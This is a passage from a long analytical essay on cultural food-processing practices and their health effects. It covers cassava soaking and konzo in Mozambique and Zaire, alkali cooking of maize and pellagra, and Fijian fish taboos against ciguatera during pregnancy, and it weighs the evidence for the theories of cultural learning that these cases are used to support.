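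A second large epidemic, with more than 600 cases, struck Mozambique in 1992 and 1993, during the last year of the war and the first year of peace. People driven from their homes by the war had turned to bitter varieties because these yielded more, matured faster and were less attractive to monkeys and wild pigs. ENN's *Konzo Associated with War in Mozambique* reports that food shortages forced families to eat the roots after a single day in the sun. The normal drying time in the Mtwara region of Tanzania is one to four weeks, according to Bainbridge (1997) in *On station trials to investigate options*. Another outbreak in Mozambique in 2005 affected more than 100 people.

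Both explanations of cassava poisoning in Africa fit Nampula province to some extent. It is hard to tell how much of the poisoning there came from the weakness of the processing method and how much from people rushing it.

### The road to Kinshasa

Bandundu, in Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), is a better test because women there had a thorough procedure and gave it up. They used to soak bitter roots for four or five nights, squeeze out the water, pound the roots to a mash and dry it, usually in balls. In 1975 a new highway connected the region to Kinshasa, the capital, and traders began to arrive in lorries.

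For *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire* (1992), Banea, Poulter and Rosling interviewed 50 women in Zaire in 1989, held group discussions and accompanied women through their daily work. The traders had wanted whole dried roots soaked for only two or three nights, because the balls and the well-soaked roots broke up on the road. Women then often cut the soaking to two nights or one. Asked why, 58 percent said they wanted to sell more cassava, 28 percent wanted to save time, and 23 percent mentioned the traders' demands.

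In private interviews, 47 of the 50 women said they still soaked their own families' roots for three nights. But in the group discussions, women said most families often ate the roots they had hurriedly prepared for sale in the dry season. Short soaking had become a taboo subject, which may be why an earlier study in the region found no link between konzo and poor preparation.

People in Kinshasa apparently didn't fall ill, so customers had no illness to complain about. Much of the poison left in whole roots probably broke down as the roots kept drying in storage and on the lorries. The harm fell on the families who produced the food. Some traders later refused roots soaked for only a night or two, but their complaint was about quality.

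The researchers also asked two local women to prepare the most bitter local variety using three shortcuts, and measured the cyanide in the flour.

| What the women dried | Soaking | Drying | Water left in the flour | Cyanide per kilogram of dry flour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole roots | 1 night | 4 days | 41% | 115 mg |
| Small pounded pieces | 1 night | 6 hours | 44% | 26 mg |
| Small pounded pieces | 2 nights | 8 hours | 17% | 185 mg |

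The small pieces from roots soaked for two nights had seven times as much cyanide as those from roots soaked for one, the opposite of what a cook would expect. Banea and colleagues think the longer soaking softened the roots so much that the pieces dried quickly, and the enzyme stopped working while much of the linamarin was still intact. The other pieces stayed damp, so the reaction continued. The experiment didn't include the full procedure, so it doesn't measure how much protection the women had lost. It does show that the effect of changing one step can depend on the other steps in ways that nobody could work out from cooking alone.

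The neighbouring region of Bas-Zaire had also supplied Kinshasa for many decades, yet it had no reported outbreaks of konzo. All 20 women the researchers interviewed there soaked their roots for at least four nights, whether to sell or to eat. Nearly all used a minimum number of nights to decide when the roots were ready, whereas none of the women in Bandundu mentioned a minimum and instead judged by signs such as floating roots, bubbles and softness.

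A fixed rule seems to have protected people better here than a cook's own judgement, which would support Henrich, but women in Bas-Zaire had other reasons to keep soaking. Their staple was chikwangue, a cooked paste that they could only make from soft roots, so too little soaking would have spoiled the meal. As with the Tukanoans' bread, an immediate benefit helped to keep a step that also prevented a delayed harm. Bas-Zaire was also less poor, grew a wider range of crops and got a better price for its dried roots. Women in Bandundu may have had a similar rule before 1975 and dropped it when keeping it became too expensive.

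### What people knew

Rosling wrote that everyone in his district had always known that cassava needed three days of processing, which was why nobody had heard of anyone being poisoned or seen these symptoms before. If he was right, people had been following a rule without having seen the paralysis it prevented, as Henrich would expect, and they broke it when they were hungry enough. Rosling was explaining the paralysis, though Mercier told the reader who posted the passage that it seemed to concern acute poisoning, whose cause people can easily discover.

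The women of Bandundu knew that badly soaked roots could cause dizziness, headaches, vomiting and diarrhoea within hours, and their families often had these symptoms. By the time of the interviews, health workers and local officials had also told them about the suspected link with konzo. The women still shortened the soaking when they needed cash. Incomplete learning can't explain this, since they had an older method that worked and a warning about the new one.

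People are less likely to have connected cassava with paralysis before doctors told them. Nzwalo and Cliff report that in the Congo "konzo" was the name of a fetish hunters used with their traps to weaken animals' legs. People thought the disease was a punishment or sorcery brought on by misusing the fetish. This explanation gave families no reason to change how they prepared their food.

Banea and colleagues suggest that health advice in Bandundu could be as simple as "Stick to grandmother's methods." They add that places where bitter cassava is new may need more complicated advice, because grandmothers there have no method to pass on.

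### Why the full procedure became too expensive

In ordinary times, a long preparation hardly affects a family's meals. A woman who puts roots in the pond every few days always has an older batch ready to eat, whether each batch takes five days or eight. Once the stored food runs out, every extra night of soaking is another night without food. Drought empties the stores, and it also makes the roots more poisonous and the diet poorer in protein. Families therefore have the strongest reason to skip a step when they most need its protection.

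High prices also shorten the preparation, even when nobody is starving. A woman who soaks her roots for only one night can sell them sooner, while the price is good, and if she sells her reserves she loses the stock that allowed her family to wait. Mlingi, Assey and colleagues (1993), in *Determinants of cyanide exposure from cassava in a konzo-affected population*, compared two neighbouring villages in northern Tanzania. Food shortage had shortened the preparation in both, but in the village with konzo, intensive trade in cassava had contributed too. A comparison of two villages is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with what women said in Bandundu.

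People who flee a war leave their stores and fields behind. They may also have to eat quickly because others will steal food left out to dry. Peace doesn't restore these things at once, which may be why the Mozambican epidemic continued after people went home.

In all these situations, the full procedure becomes noticeably harder to carry out, while its main benefit stays invisible. Copying healthier neighbours would help little, because konzo takes weeks to appear and most people who eat poorly processed flour never get it. A family that hurries will usually look better off at first, because it has food to eat or money from the sale.

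### The wetting method

Researchers have since developed a way to reduce the cyanide in flour just before cooking. A woman puts the flour in a basin and marks its level on the side. She stirs in water until the flour, which sinks at first, rises back to the mark. She spreads the wet flour no more than a centimetre thick, leaves it for two hours in the sun or five in the shade, and then cooks it as usual. The water restarts the reaction that releases cyanide, which stopped when the flour dried, and the thin layer lets the cyanide escape into the air.

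Banea, Bradbury and colleagues tested the method in six Congolese villages with 4,588 people, 144 of whom had konzo. They taught 10 to 12 leading women in each village, and each of these taught 10 to 15 others. Village committees then checked that households were using the method. Between September 2013 and July 2014, the villages' average flour cyanide levels fell from 19–41 milligrams per kilogram to 8–12. By the end, 68 to 94 percent of families used the method regularly. The researchers found no new cases of konzo, although 2013 had been the worst year on record in these villages, with 29.

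The trial had no comparison villages, and it ended in July, when konzo usually peaks. Even so, the drop in cases was large, and the thiocyanate in children's urine, which the body makes from cyanide, fell by more than half. The programme cost $75,000, or about $16 per person. Together with earlier trials, it reached nearly 10,000 people in 13 villages, and women in nearby villages began learning the method by word of mouth.

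Women in Mozambique were less interested. *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* reports that 30 to 40 percent of households adopted it in two villages and fewer in the third. Rainfall was normal and there were few or no new cases of konzo, so the women had little reason to add several hours to preparing a meal. In the Congolese villages, new cases were appearing every year. People took up the method most readily where they could still see the disease, which is a problem if the method is to be in use before the next drought.

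According to *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide*, the Congolese national nutrition programme has since sponsored the wetting method in Kahemba, another badly affected area, and plans to extend its work across the country. Plant breeders are also working on the root. *Modern breeding of root, tuber, and bulb crops*, a 2026 review, describes breeding and gene editing as ways to reduce the risk of konzo, but calls proper preparation the most important measure for poorer countries.

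Farmers in the six trial villages plant bitter cassava almost exclusively, because thieves often take the sweet, less poisonous kind. Women in Malawi told researchers that they preferred bitter varieties for much the same reason, and that they saw neither the poison nor the work of removing it as a problem.

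## Maize, alkali cooking and pellagra

Unlike bitter cassava, maize contains no poison that a cook has to remove, but people who eat little else may not get enough niacin (vitamin B3) and can develop pellagra. The disease causes a rash on skin exposed to the sun, diarrhoea, dementia and sometimes death. *The Rise and Fall of Pellagra in the American South* (Clay, Schmick and Troesken, 2017) reports that it takes about six months to appear in healthy people on a poor diet. It usually goes away within a few months once they eat better.

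Many Indigenous peoples of the Americas heated dried maize kernels in water with an alkali, which helps to prevent pellagra, although they knew nothing about vitamins. Cooks in Mexico and Central America, where limestone is common, mostly used slaked lime. Further north, they more often used lye strained from wood ash, according to *The experimental identification of nixtamalized maize through starch spherulites* (Johnson and Marston, 2019). *Mycotoxins during the Processes of Nixtamalization and Tortilla Production* describes the Mexican procedure. A cook heats the kernels in lime water, leaves them overnight, pours off the liquid and washes away the loosened hulls. She then grinds the kernels with water into the dough for tortillas.

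### Why alkali helps

Most of the niacin in cereals is bound to larger molecules, and people can absorb only about 25 to 30 percent of this bound niacin, according to *Biological Properties of Vitamins of the B-Complex, Part 1*. Alkali breaks the bond, and *Traditional Foods From Maize (Zea mays L.) in Europe* cites measurements in which it freed 8 to 65 percent of the niacin in maize. *The availability of bound nicotinic acid to the rat* reports that niacin-deficient rats and pigs recovered when they were fed maize treated with lime.

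But *Chemical changes*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, reports that maize also loses 28 to 36 percent of its niacin when it is made into tortillas. In one laboratory test, a stomach enzyme released 69 percent of the niacin from raw maize and the same share from lime-cooked maize. On this evidence, lime makes niacin only slightly easier to absorb.

Protein may explain the rest of the benefit. The body can make niacin from tryptophan, an amino acid, so a poor diet causes pellagra only if it lacks both niacin and tryptophan, according to *Tryptophan Metabolism*. Maize has little tryptophan. *Extrusion and nixtamalization conditions influence the magnitude of change in the nutrients* reports the view that lime improves the balance of amino acids, and that this matters more than the freed niacin. But measurements of the amino acids are inconsistent. Lime cooking reduced leucine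 by 21 percent in one study that FAO cites and barely changed it in another.

Even with laboratories, nutritionists have disagreed about why alkali cooking prevents pellagra, and no cook could have worked it out. Cooks also had other ways to protect their families, since beans, milk and eggs all supply tryptophan.

### Katz's comparison of societies

In a 1974 paper in *Science*, Katz, Hediger and Valleroy compared traditional maize processing across societies in the Americas. Solomon Katz later summarised the result in an encyclopedia article, *Cuisine, Evolution of*. Societies that both grew and ate a great deal of maize always used alkali, from limestone, roasted shells or wood ash, while some others that had maize did not. Katz considers this a classic example of how cooking evolves by trial and error to make up for what a staple crop lacks.

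The association makes it unlikely that alkali use was a local habit unrelated to how much maize people ate. But it doesn't show how the habit spread, because several explanations would produce the same association. Societies that came to depend on maize without alkali may have suffered until they changed their cooking, gave up maize or died out. Perhaps only people who already used alkali could live on maize without falling ill. Or health may have had nothing to do with it, and people who cooked maize every day simply had the most use for a quick way to remove the hulls.

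The societies may not be independent cases either. Briggs (2017), in *A Gendered Approach to Assessing Differences in the Hominy Foodway*, describes people in the Black Warrior Valley of Alabama who took up maize farming between AD 1000 and 1120 and began cooking with alkali in the same period. If they got the crop and the recipe together, they had no chance to learn the recipe from experience with pellagra. If twenty maize-dependent societies had all inherited the recipe from two older ones, the association would rest on two independent cases.

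Archaeologists infer that Mesoamericans used alkali by about 1500 to 1200 BC from stone slabs of that age that people seem to have used to grind cooked maize. Johnson and Marston looked for more direct evidence. They soaked maize in lime water for 14 hours, cooked it for seven at about 85°C, and found that some of the starch had formed tiny radial structures called spherulites. Archaeologists could look for these on old pots and grinding stones to date the practice better. If they found spherulites from before people lived mainly on maize, alkali cooking would have come before the harm it prevented, as Arroyo-Kalin has proposed for the grating of cassava.

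### What a cook notices the same day

Mercier and Morin's objection to the cassava story, that people rest their dough because they like the bread, applies even more strongly to maize. Lime breaks down the hull in about an hour of cooking, so it washes off. According to Johnson and Marston, lime also makes the maize easier to shape and gives it a distinctive taste. A cook who left out the lime would notice all of these differences before the meal was over.

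FAO's *Processing of whole maize* reports that cooks use less lime and a shorter cooking time for freshly harvested maize, and more lime and a longer time for old, dry grain. This suggests they are judging how soft the kernels are, since they can't tell how much niacin their bodies will absorb.

Alkali cooking does waste some maize. In one study of rural households, maize lost 15 to 17 percent of its dry weight while being made into dough. But another study found that about two thirds of the lost material was fibre and only a fifth was starch. If those proportions hold for home cooking, a family loses roughly 3 percent of its maize as starch, which it might well accept for better tortillas.

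Making dough can't be the reason for alkali cooking everywhere, because many peoples north of Mexico ate their maize as stew or porridge. They would still have had reason to remove the hulls, and may have liked the taste. Katz grants that people are often more conscious of making food palatable than of its effect on their health. He may still be right about why the palatable version is also the healthy one, but the association he found doesn't show that.

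### Maize in Europe

Farmers were growing maize at Seville by 1498, according to *Maize as a Food*. They did not adopt alkali cooking along with the crop, and Southern Foodways Alliance's *Malnourished* suggests that they didn't know about it. Hektoen International (2018) reports that pellagra was endemic in Europe by the 1730s. It spread from Spain to Italy, France and Romania. Its name comes from the Italian for "rough skin".

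Europeans lived with pellagra for about two hundred years, and the only general response Katz describes is that they gradually ate less maize. He thinks niacin deficiency takes so long to develop that "the appropriate cuisine practice may not ever evolve". But it takes just as long to develop in Mexico, which is a problem for his own account. One possible answer is that Mexicans had thousands of years to find the practice and Europeans only a few hundred.

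Europeans may also have skipped alkali cooking because its same-day benefits were of little use to them. They had mills that ground dry grain, and many ate maize as a porridge, such as Italian polenta, so they didn't need lime to remove the hulls or to hold a tortilla together.

Imitation couldn't help much either. If no household in a village cooked with alkali, nobody there could copy the practice. Healthier neighbours typically had meat and milk, which a poor family might have wanted but couldn't afford.

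### Pellagra in the American South

Native people in the American South had long made hominy by cooking maize in lye. Other Southerners ate some hominy, but much less than ordinary cornmeal. In a 1935–36 survey, rural Southern households used 1.29 pounds of cornmeal per person per week and only 0.08 pounds of hominy grits. The rest of a poor family's diet was mainly salt pork and molasses, which contain little niacin.

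In 1902 a Georgia farmer told an Atlanta doctor, H. F. Harris, that he had fallen ill every spring for 15 years and recovered by the end of every summer. Harris recognised pellagra and told him to move to a cooler climate and avoid rotten corn, according to American Heritage's *forgotten plague*. Understandably, neither man blamed an ordinary diet, since the farmer probably ate much the same food for most of the year and got better without giving it up for good.

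Early counts of pellagra cases vary widely. Hektoen International gives nearly 16,000 reported cases in eight Southern states by 1912, while Discover magazine gives 30,000 for South Carolina alone. At the peak in 1928, about 230,000 Southerners had pellagra and more than 7,000 a year died of it, according to Clay and colleagues. Marks reports in *Epidemiologists Explain Pellagra* that more than two thirds of those who died of it in the South were women and half were African American.

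### Goldberger's experiments

Pellagra cases clustered in families, mill villages, asylums and orphanages because people who live together usually eat the same food. Many American doctors understandably took the clustering as a sign that the disease was contagious, and some treated it with Salvarsan, a drug for syphilis.

In 1914 the US Surgeon General put Joseph Goldberger, a government doctor who had worked on epidemics, in charge of its pellagra research. Goldberger noticed that asylum inmates got the disease while the nurses and attendants did not. An infection should have spread to the staff, but diet could explain the difference because the staff had better food.

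He first tried to prevent pellagra at two orphanages in Jackson, Mississippi, by having the children given more milk, eggs, meat and beans. He followed 172 children who had already had the disease, and only one relapsed within a year. Pellagra can come and go on its own, and the orphanages had no comparison group. But a similar trial at a Georgia asylum did have one. Nearly half the patients on the usual diet relapsed, compared with none on the improved diet.

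Goldberger then tried to cause pellagra through diet. In 1915, eleven healthy men at a Mississippi prison farm agreed to live on maize, white flour, rice, syrup and a few vegetables in return for pardons. Six developed pellagra within about six months. Some doctors still believed pellagra was infectious, so in 1916 Goldberger, his wife and colleagues, 16 volunteers in all, injected themselves with patients' blood or swallowed their skin scales and excrement. None developed pellagra.

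These groups were small, but a poor diet made so many people ill that Goldberger didn't need thousands of subjects. Families who ate this diet at home had no comparison group.

### Mills, cotton and a beetle

Industrial milling made Southern cornmeal less nourishing in a way buyers could not see. Around 1900, mills in the Midwest began using the Beall degerminator, a machine that removed the germ, the oily part of the kernel that grows into a new plant. The resulting meal was finer and kept longer. Clay and colleagues cite a survey of six South Carolina mill towns in which almost 60 percent of residents ate shipped cornmeal every day and 80 percent never ate the local kind.

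Clay and colleagues write that degerminated meal had much less niacin, but FAO's figures suggest that degermination itself caused a smaller loss, because the germ holds only about 10 percent of a kernel's niacin. The loss of protein may have mattered more. FAO's *Chemical changes* also reports that arepa flour, from which millers remove both germ and hull, has about half the protein quality of whole maize. The varieties that Midwestern farmers grew were also 30 to 50 percent lower in niacin than the sweet corn common in the South.

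Goldberger and his colleague Edgar Sydenstricker blamed the cotton economy for the bad diets. Farmers planted cotton instead of food, often because they were in debt, and families then bought cheap cornmeal from elsewhere. As with the cassava trade in Bandundu, the market made a harmful diet profitable. But cotton counties might have had more pellagra for other reasons, such as poverty.

Clay and colleagues tested the idea by studying the arrival of the boll weevil, a beetle that destroys cotton and that farmers could do little to stop. It spread through North and South Carolina between 1917 and 1922. They compared pellagra deaths in 141 counties before and after it arrived. Deaths fell 31 percent more in the counties that had grown the most cotton than in other infested counties. The difference in death rates was smaller, about 14 percent, because some people had left the cotton counties.

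The beetle made farmers poorer, so higher incomes can't explain the improvement. Farmers in the main cotton counties planted more maize, as well as more peanuts and sweet potatoes, which are rich in niacin. Death rates from typhoid, tuberculosis, measles and pneumonia did not fall significantly, which suggests that the improvement came from food rather than better health in general.

When cotton recovered in the late 1920s, pellagra became more common again. Southerners had just had several years with less of the disease, but their better diet had not become a custom, and they returned to the one that caused pellagra. Some may have noticed the improvement but been unable to afford anything else.

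### Niacin and enriched flour

Goldberger had shown how to prevent pellagra by 1915, thirteen years before deaths peaked, but he did not know which substance the diet lacked. Conrad Elvehjem found it in 1937 by studying dogs, which get a similar disease called black tongue. *Balancing NAD+ deficits with nicotinamide riboside* describes how his team turned 400 grams of liver into 2.5 grams of a powder that cured the dogs, and later identified the active substance as niacin.

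Manufacturers could now add niacin to flour. South Carolina required it in bread and flour in 1942 and in cornmeal and grits in 1943, and North Carolina followed in 1945. Families could keep cooking without alkali and did not need to know what the mill had added. Pellagra had already been falling sharply since 1937, and it was almost gone from the United States by the 1950s.

Pellagra still occurs in sub-Saharan Africa, where some people eat more maize than Mexicans do. According to the FAO, Malawians ate the most maize in the world from 1979 to 1981, at 469 grams per person per day, compared with 329 in Mexico. In 1990 thousands of Mozambican refugees in Malawi developed pellagra after groundnuts, their main source of niacin, disappeared from their maize rations.

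*What is nixtamalization?*, from the international maize and wheat research centre CIMMYT, argues that people elsewhere could easily adopt alkali cooking because it needs only whole maize, lime and ordinary kitchen utensils. But *Developing an Acceptable Nixtamalised Maize Product for South African Consumers* reports that few people in Africa know of the method. The researchers set out to make a version that South Africans would like to eat.

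## Fish taboos in pregnancy and breastfeeding

Nobody recorded how cooks in the Amazon or Mexico learned their recipes, so the evidence that they copied healthier neighbours is indirect. On Yasawa Island in Fiji, women give up certain fish while they are pregnant or breastfeeding, and researchers could ask who had taught them to. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, argue that these taboos protect children from a poison in the fish, and that women learn the taboos mostly from their families and partly from respected older women. Joseph Henrich, one of the two, also made the case about cassava.

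### A poison that builds up in big fish

The poison causes ciguatera, the most common kind of fish poisoning. *Algal-dromes* traces the poison to microscopic algae that live on seaweed and debris around coral reefs. Small animals swallow the algae as they graze, and the toxin builds up in the bigger fish that eat them. Large predators such as barracuda, grouper, snapper and moray eels often carry the most. About 50,000 people a year are thought to fall ill, though doctors miss many cases. Few patients die.

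A fisherman can't pick out a toxic fish by looking at it, and most fish of the risky species carry little or no toxin. Cooking doesn't make a toxic fish safe, because the toxin withstands heat, cold and acid, according to *Epidemiology and Toxicology of Ciguatera Poisoning in the Colombian Caribbean*. Larger and longer-lived fish are more likely to be dangerous, so size is a rough guide to the risk.

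Adults who eat a toxic fish soon notice the effects. *Human Poisoning from Marine Toxins* reports that vomiting and diarrhoea begin within about 12 hours, and nerve symptoms usually within two days. Many patients feel burning or pain when they touch something cold.

Doctors know much less about the danger to a child. Harm is plausible, but nobody knows how often it happens when a mother is ill. *Risk Assessment of Shellfish Toxins* concludes that the toxin can probably cross the placenta, and describes a woman who ate a toxic fish two days before her baby was due. Nursing mothers have also passed the toxin on in their milk. *An Updated Review of Ciguatera Fish Poisoning* calls such reports isolated, and describes another woman who fell ill 32 weeks into her pregnancy, with no apparent effect on the fetus at the time.

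### The taboos on Yasawa

Henrich and Henrich worked in three villages of 100 to 250 people, who grow yams and cassava and get most of their protein from reef fish. Of the 60 randomly chosen adults they interviewed, 58 percent said they had had fish poisoning, about twice on average. The worst symptoms lasted about a week, and milder ones could last a month.

Interviewers then went through a checklist of 17 foods with the villages' mothers. The researchers had chosen moray eel, barracuda and rock cod as the most toxic items, and shark and sea turtle as moderately toxic. The other twelve included octopus, freshwater eel, fruit and yams. Seventy women answered about pregnancy and 61 about breastfeeding. For each of the five toxic animals, more than 87 percent of the women said it was taboo during pregnancy. No other food reached 40 percent, and seven stayed below 5 percent.

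A checklist can suggest answers, so the interviewers had first asked each woman to name the forbidden foods herself. The women named the same animals, along with red snapper, which is also highly toxic, but they did not name most kinds of fish.

Henrich and Henrich, in *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for the Evolution of Cultural Adaptations*, describe two groups of forbidden fish that women often named. One was "poison fish", which included moray eel, barracuda, rock cod and red snapper. The other was "big fish" or "sliced fish", meaning any fish large enough to need cutting up with a bush knife. Villagers count sharks and turtles as sliced fish but not as poison fish, so pregnant women avoid them too. A woman can follow the size rule without knowing anything about algae, and it roughly matches how the toxin builds up.

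The taboos keep pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating turtle and moray eel, which villagers prize. On twelve Saturdays over a year, the forbidden species made up 17 percent, by weight, of the fish that spear fishermen brought home. That figure excludes sharks and barracuda, which people catch with hook and line. Women could still eat most of the catch, so they didn't have to give up their main source of protein.

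The women relax some of the rules while breastfeeding. The share who called shark taboo fell from 87 percent for pregnancy to 52 percent for breastfeeding, and for turtle it fell from 90 to 30 percent. The change may be a sensible compromise, since nursing mothers need more food and these two animals are the least toxic of the five, or a baby may be less vulnerable than a fetus. Henrich and Henrich admit that they thought of these explanations after seeing the results.

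### How much poisoning the taboos prevent

Almost nobody breaks the taboos, so the researchers could not simply compare women who keep them with women who break them. Instead, they asked 75 women to recall their 269 pregnancies and any fish poisoning they had ever had, and compared poisoning rates at different times of the women's lives.

| Time of life | Poisonings per woman per year | Reduction from the ordinary rate |
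|---|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 0.070 | |
| Pregnant | 0.043 | 39% |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 0.048 | 31% |
| Breastfeeding | 0.027 | 61% |

The paper's abstract reports a reduction in poisonings of 30 percent during pregnancy and 60 percent during breastfeeding. The 30 percent matches the last 28 weeks of pregnancy, but the reduction over the whole pregnancy is nearly 40 percent. The lower figure better measures the taboos' effect, because many women with pregnancy sickness can't stand the smell of any fish in the first three months, and their nausea probably prevents some of the early poisonings.

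These rates are based on few poisonings. The 75 women had been pregnant for about 2.7 years each, or about 200 years in total. That implies roughly nine poisonings during pregnancy, compared with 14 at the ordinary rate. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The women had also breastfed for about 350 years in total, which implies nine or ten poisonings, compared with 25 at the ordinary rate. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap.

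These counts are approximate, because the published rates are averages across women. Henrich and Henrich compared each woman's own rates and found that even the difference for pregnancy was very unlikely to be due to chance. But when poisonings are rare, their test can exaggerate the difference between a short period and a long one, because most women will have had none in the short period whatever they ate. The breastfeeding result is therefore more convincing.

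Memory may also have distorted the results. A woman who is sure she ate no dangerous fish while pregnant may be less likely to date a poisoning to her pregnancy. Women may also eat differently during pregnancy and breastfeeding for reasons unrelated to the taboos. Henrich and Henrich accept that their figures don't prove the taboos caused the reduction. But they point out that breastfeeding women crave fish and need more food than usual, yet have the fewest poisonings.

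Two details fit their explanation less well. The taboos are strictest during pregnancy, but women had more poisonings then than while breastfeeding, perhaps because pregnancy makes them more sensitive to toxins. Poisonings also fell less during pregnancy than one might expect. Pregnant women avoid barracuda, red snapper, rock cod and moray eel, the fish villagers most often named when recalling what had caused their latest poisoning, so they should have escaped a large share of the usual poisonings. Some may have eaten forbidden fish, or become ill from small amounts of toxin in other fish.

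If the estimates are right, the taboos prevent one poisoning in about 50 pregnancies. In a village with five births a year, that would be about one case every ten years, and not every case would harm the child, so a villager would find the benefit very hard to see.

### Who teaches the taboos

When interviewers asked women how they had learned what to avoid, fewer than 5 percent mentioned their own experience, and all of them also mentioned other people. Across the three villages, 77 percent had learned from their mothers, 61 percent from their grandmothers and 37 percent from their mothers-in-law.

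In the neighbouring villages of Teci and Dalomo, 31 percent of women also mentioned elders outside their close family, and 23 percent mentioned *yalewa vuku*, or "wise women", whom people respect for their knowledge of medicinal plants, birth and child care. (Some women gave more than one answer.) Villagers largely agreed on who these women were. When the researchers asked everyone over seven, one woman received 60 nominations, nearly twice as many as anyone else, and 111 people received none. Older women and women with a reputation for knowing about plants received more nominations.

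This is direct evidence of prestige bias, which the cassava and maize cases lack. In Henrich's theory, attention to respected elders matters because it can correct mistakes that arise when daughters copy only their mothers. But this works only if the respected women have better customs than other people. Henrich and Henrich acknowledge this in a note, but they didn't test whether the wise women had healthier children or fewer poisonings. So Clarke and Heyes's question of why prestige should go to people with better practices remains open here.

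In the third village, Bukama, nobody mentioned wise women and only 8 percent mentioned elders, yet the taboos were the same except for the one on octopus. Mothers and grandmothers seem able to maintain the taboos without help, at least for a while. A luxury resort opened on Bukama's land in 1992, and about three quarters of the adults work there. Henrich and Henrich suspect that people in Bukama now admire success in business more than traditional knowledge. If so, they expect the taboos there to drift away from the toxic species over the next few generations.

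Social pressure also helps keep the taboos in place. Most women said people would be angry with a mother who ate forbidden fish and would do something about it, though nobody expected anything worse than a scolding. More than half the time, women added that the person scolding her would explain that she could hurt the baby.

Beyond that, women disagreed about what the fish would do. Some said shark gives a baby rough skin, or that moray eel gives it "smelly joints". Others didn't know, and a few thought nothing would happen. About two thirds of mothers could name a case in which a forbidden food had harmed a child, but many told the same few stories with different details. The researchers heard of no such case for most of the forbidden species. This suggests that women usually learn the rule first and hear the reasons later.

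### A danger adults can see

Mercier and Morin explained the resting of cassava dough by a benefit that cooks notice for themselves. A similar explanation may account for much of the Fijian case. Most adults had been ill from fish, and they had a name for the fish responsible. From there, a woman could easily infer that food which can make her ill might also hurt her baby. Villagers therefore didn't have to choose foods at random, which would have picked out the five toxic ones on the checklist only about once in 6,200 tries.

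Villagers eat these fish the rest of the time because most of them are harmless and good to eat, but pregnancy is a reason to be more careful. On Tikopia, another Pacific island, nobody eats moray eel at any time, though archaeological remains show that islanders ate it for a long time after they settled there.

This explanation works less well for sharks and turtles, which Yasawans don't consider poisonous. Experience with large fish may have led to a general rule about size, or the rule may have spread because families who followed it had healthier children. Turtles are weak evidence for either account, because scientists have not yet identified the toxins that cause turtle poisoning.

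The rule is probably old. In the early 1930s the anthropologist Laura Thompson recorded a pregnancy taboo on "sliced fish", including turtles and moray eels, at the opposite end of Fiji. People there used almost exactly the same words as Yasawans do now, and said that a child would be sick if its mother broke the taboo. The custom has therefore lasted at least several generations, while the reefs and the diet there seem to have changed little.

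A taboo on large fish could also protect children from mercury. According to *Helping Mom Help Baby*, mercury accumulates in big, long-lived predatory fish, passes into breast milk and can disturb an infant's mental development. Unlike ciguatera, it doesn't leave the mother with burning hands the next morning, so it is a better example of a hidden harm. Henrich and Henrich's study didn't cover mercury, so we don't know whether the taboo has protected children on Yasawa from it. Giving up fish altogether would be a poor solution because fish supplies omega-3 fats and several vitamins that benefit pregnant women, as *Mercury Contamination in Fish* stresses.

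### Taboos on harmless foods

Some Yasawan women also avoid foods that are safe. During pregnancy, 37 percent said octopus was taboo, 19 percent said freshwater eel, and about a fifth said pork. Henrich and Henrich attribute these taboos to the way people think about animals, so the taboos may be cases of cultural attraction.

Freshwater eels are not toxic, but they look like moray eels. Asked to compare ten kinds of creature, 55 adults judged these two especially alike. A woman who has heard conflicting advice about freshwater eels might therefore extend the moray taboo to them. If so, women who avoid freshwater eels should also be less sure of the other rules. They agreed with the majority slightly less often on the rest of the checklist, 87 percent of the time compared with 93 percent. But the result would be the same if these women tended to answer "taboo" whenever they were unsure, without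 considering how eels resemble one another.

Octopus is hard to classify. Of 140 adults, 44 percent called octopus and squid a kind of fish and 39 percent called them another kind of animal. The researchers suggest that people find hard-to-classify animals strange and are quick to forbid them. This is plausible, but they tested only whether people disagree about how to classify octopus, not whether this makes anyone avoid it.

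The taboo on spices seems to come from what mothers notice. More women avoid spices while breastfeeding than during pregnancy, and some said that spicy food upsets a nursing baby's stomach. Medical opinion is divided, but a mother can at least watch her baby after she eats it.

### Pregnancy sickness

Taboos aside, many pregnant women change their diet because they feel sick in the first months and lose their taste for certain foods. Some biologists think these aversions evolved to keep toxins and germs away from the fetus while its organs are forming. Others think the aversions push women who live on one or two staples towards a more varied diet.

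*Food Aversions and Cravings during Pregnancy on Yasawa Island, Fiji* (2016) supports the first idea. Women's aversions were mainly to foods likely to make pregnancy riskier, and their cravings were mainly for nourishing foods that posed little danger.

These aversions don't explain the taboos, however. Henrich and Henrich found no link between the foods that disgusted women early in pregnancy and the foods they considered taboo. Women readily explained how they had learned the taboos, but thought it was crazy to ask how they had learned to feel disgust.

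Aversions look less protective in Ethiopia. In *Food aversion during pregnancy and its association with nutritional status*, 69 percent of pregnant women in a southern district reported at least one aversion. Nearly half of these women had an aversion to cereals and almost as many to enset, a starchy staple, but only about 5 percent to meat. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* also found that cereals were the most common aversion, followed by eggs, and that meat was the most common craving. Women there seem to be tired of their staple foods, which fits the variety explanation better than the poison one.

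### Fruit in South India

For *Innate food aversions and culturally transmitted food taboos in pregnant women* (2017), Placek, Madhivanan and Hagen interviewed 102 pregnant women near Mysore in southern India to compare their aversions with their taboos. Seventy-two lived in farming villages, and 30 were Jenu Kurubas, former hunter-gatherers whom the government had moved out of the forest. Each woman rated photographs of 31 foods, then listed the foods that made her feel ill and the ones she avoided because someone had told her to.

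The two lists were largely different. The most common aversion was to rice and other grains, reported by 29 percent of women. Aversions to spicy food were concentrated early in pregnancy, as expected if they protect the fetus from plant toxins. But women with more exposure to infection weren't more likely to dislike or avoid meat, which is evidence against the idea that these habits protect them from germs.

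The most common taboo was on fruit, especially papaya and jackfruit, which 70 percent of women avoided. About half avoided some vegetable, and 41 percent some meat. The women mainly feared miscarriage and *kembara*, an illness that gives babies a rash or makes it hard for them to breathe. Many also said that certain foods produce too much "heat" in the body. In the region's traditional medicine, pregnant women are supposed to prevent this heat, which is unrelated to spice or temperature, by eating "cooling" foods.

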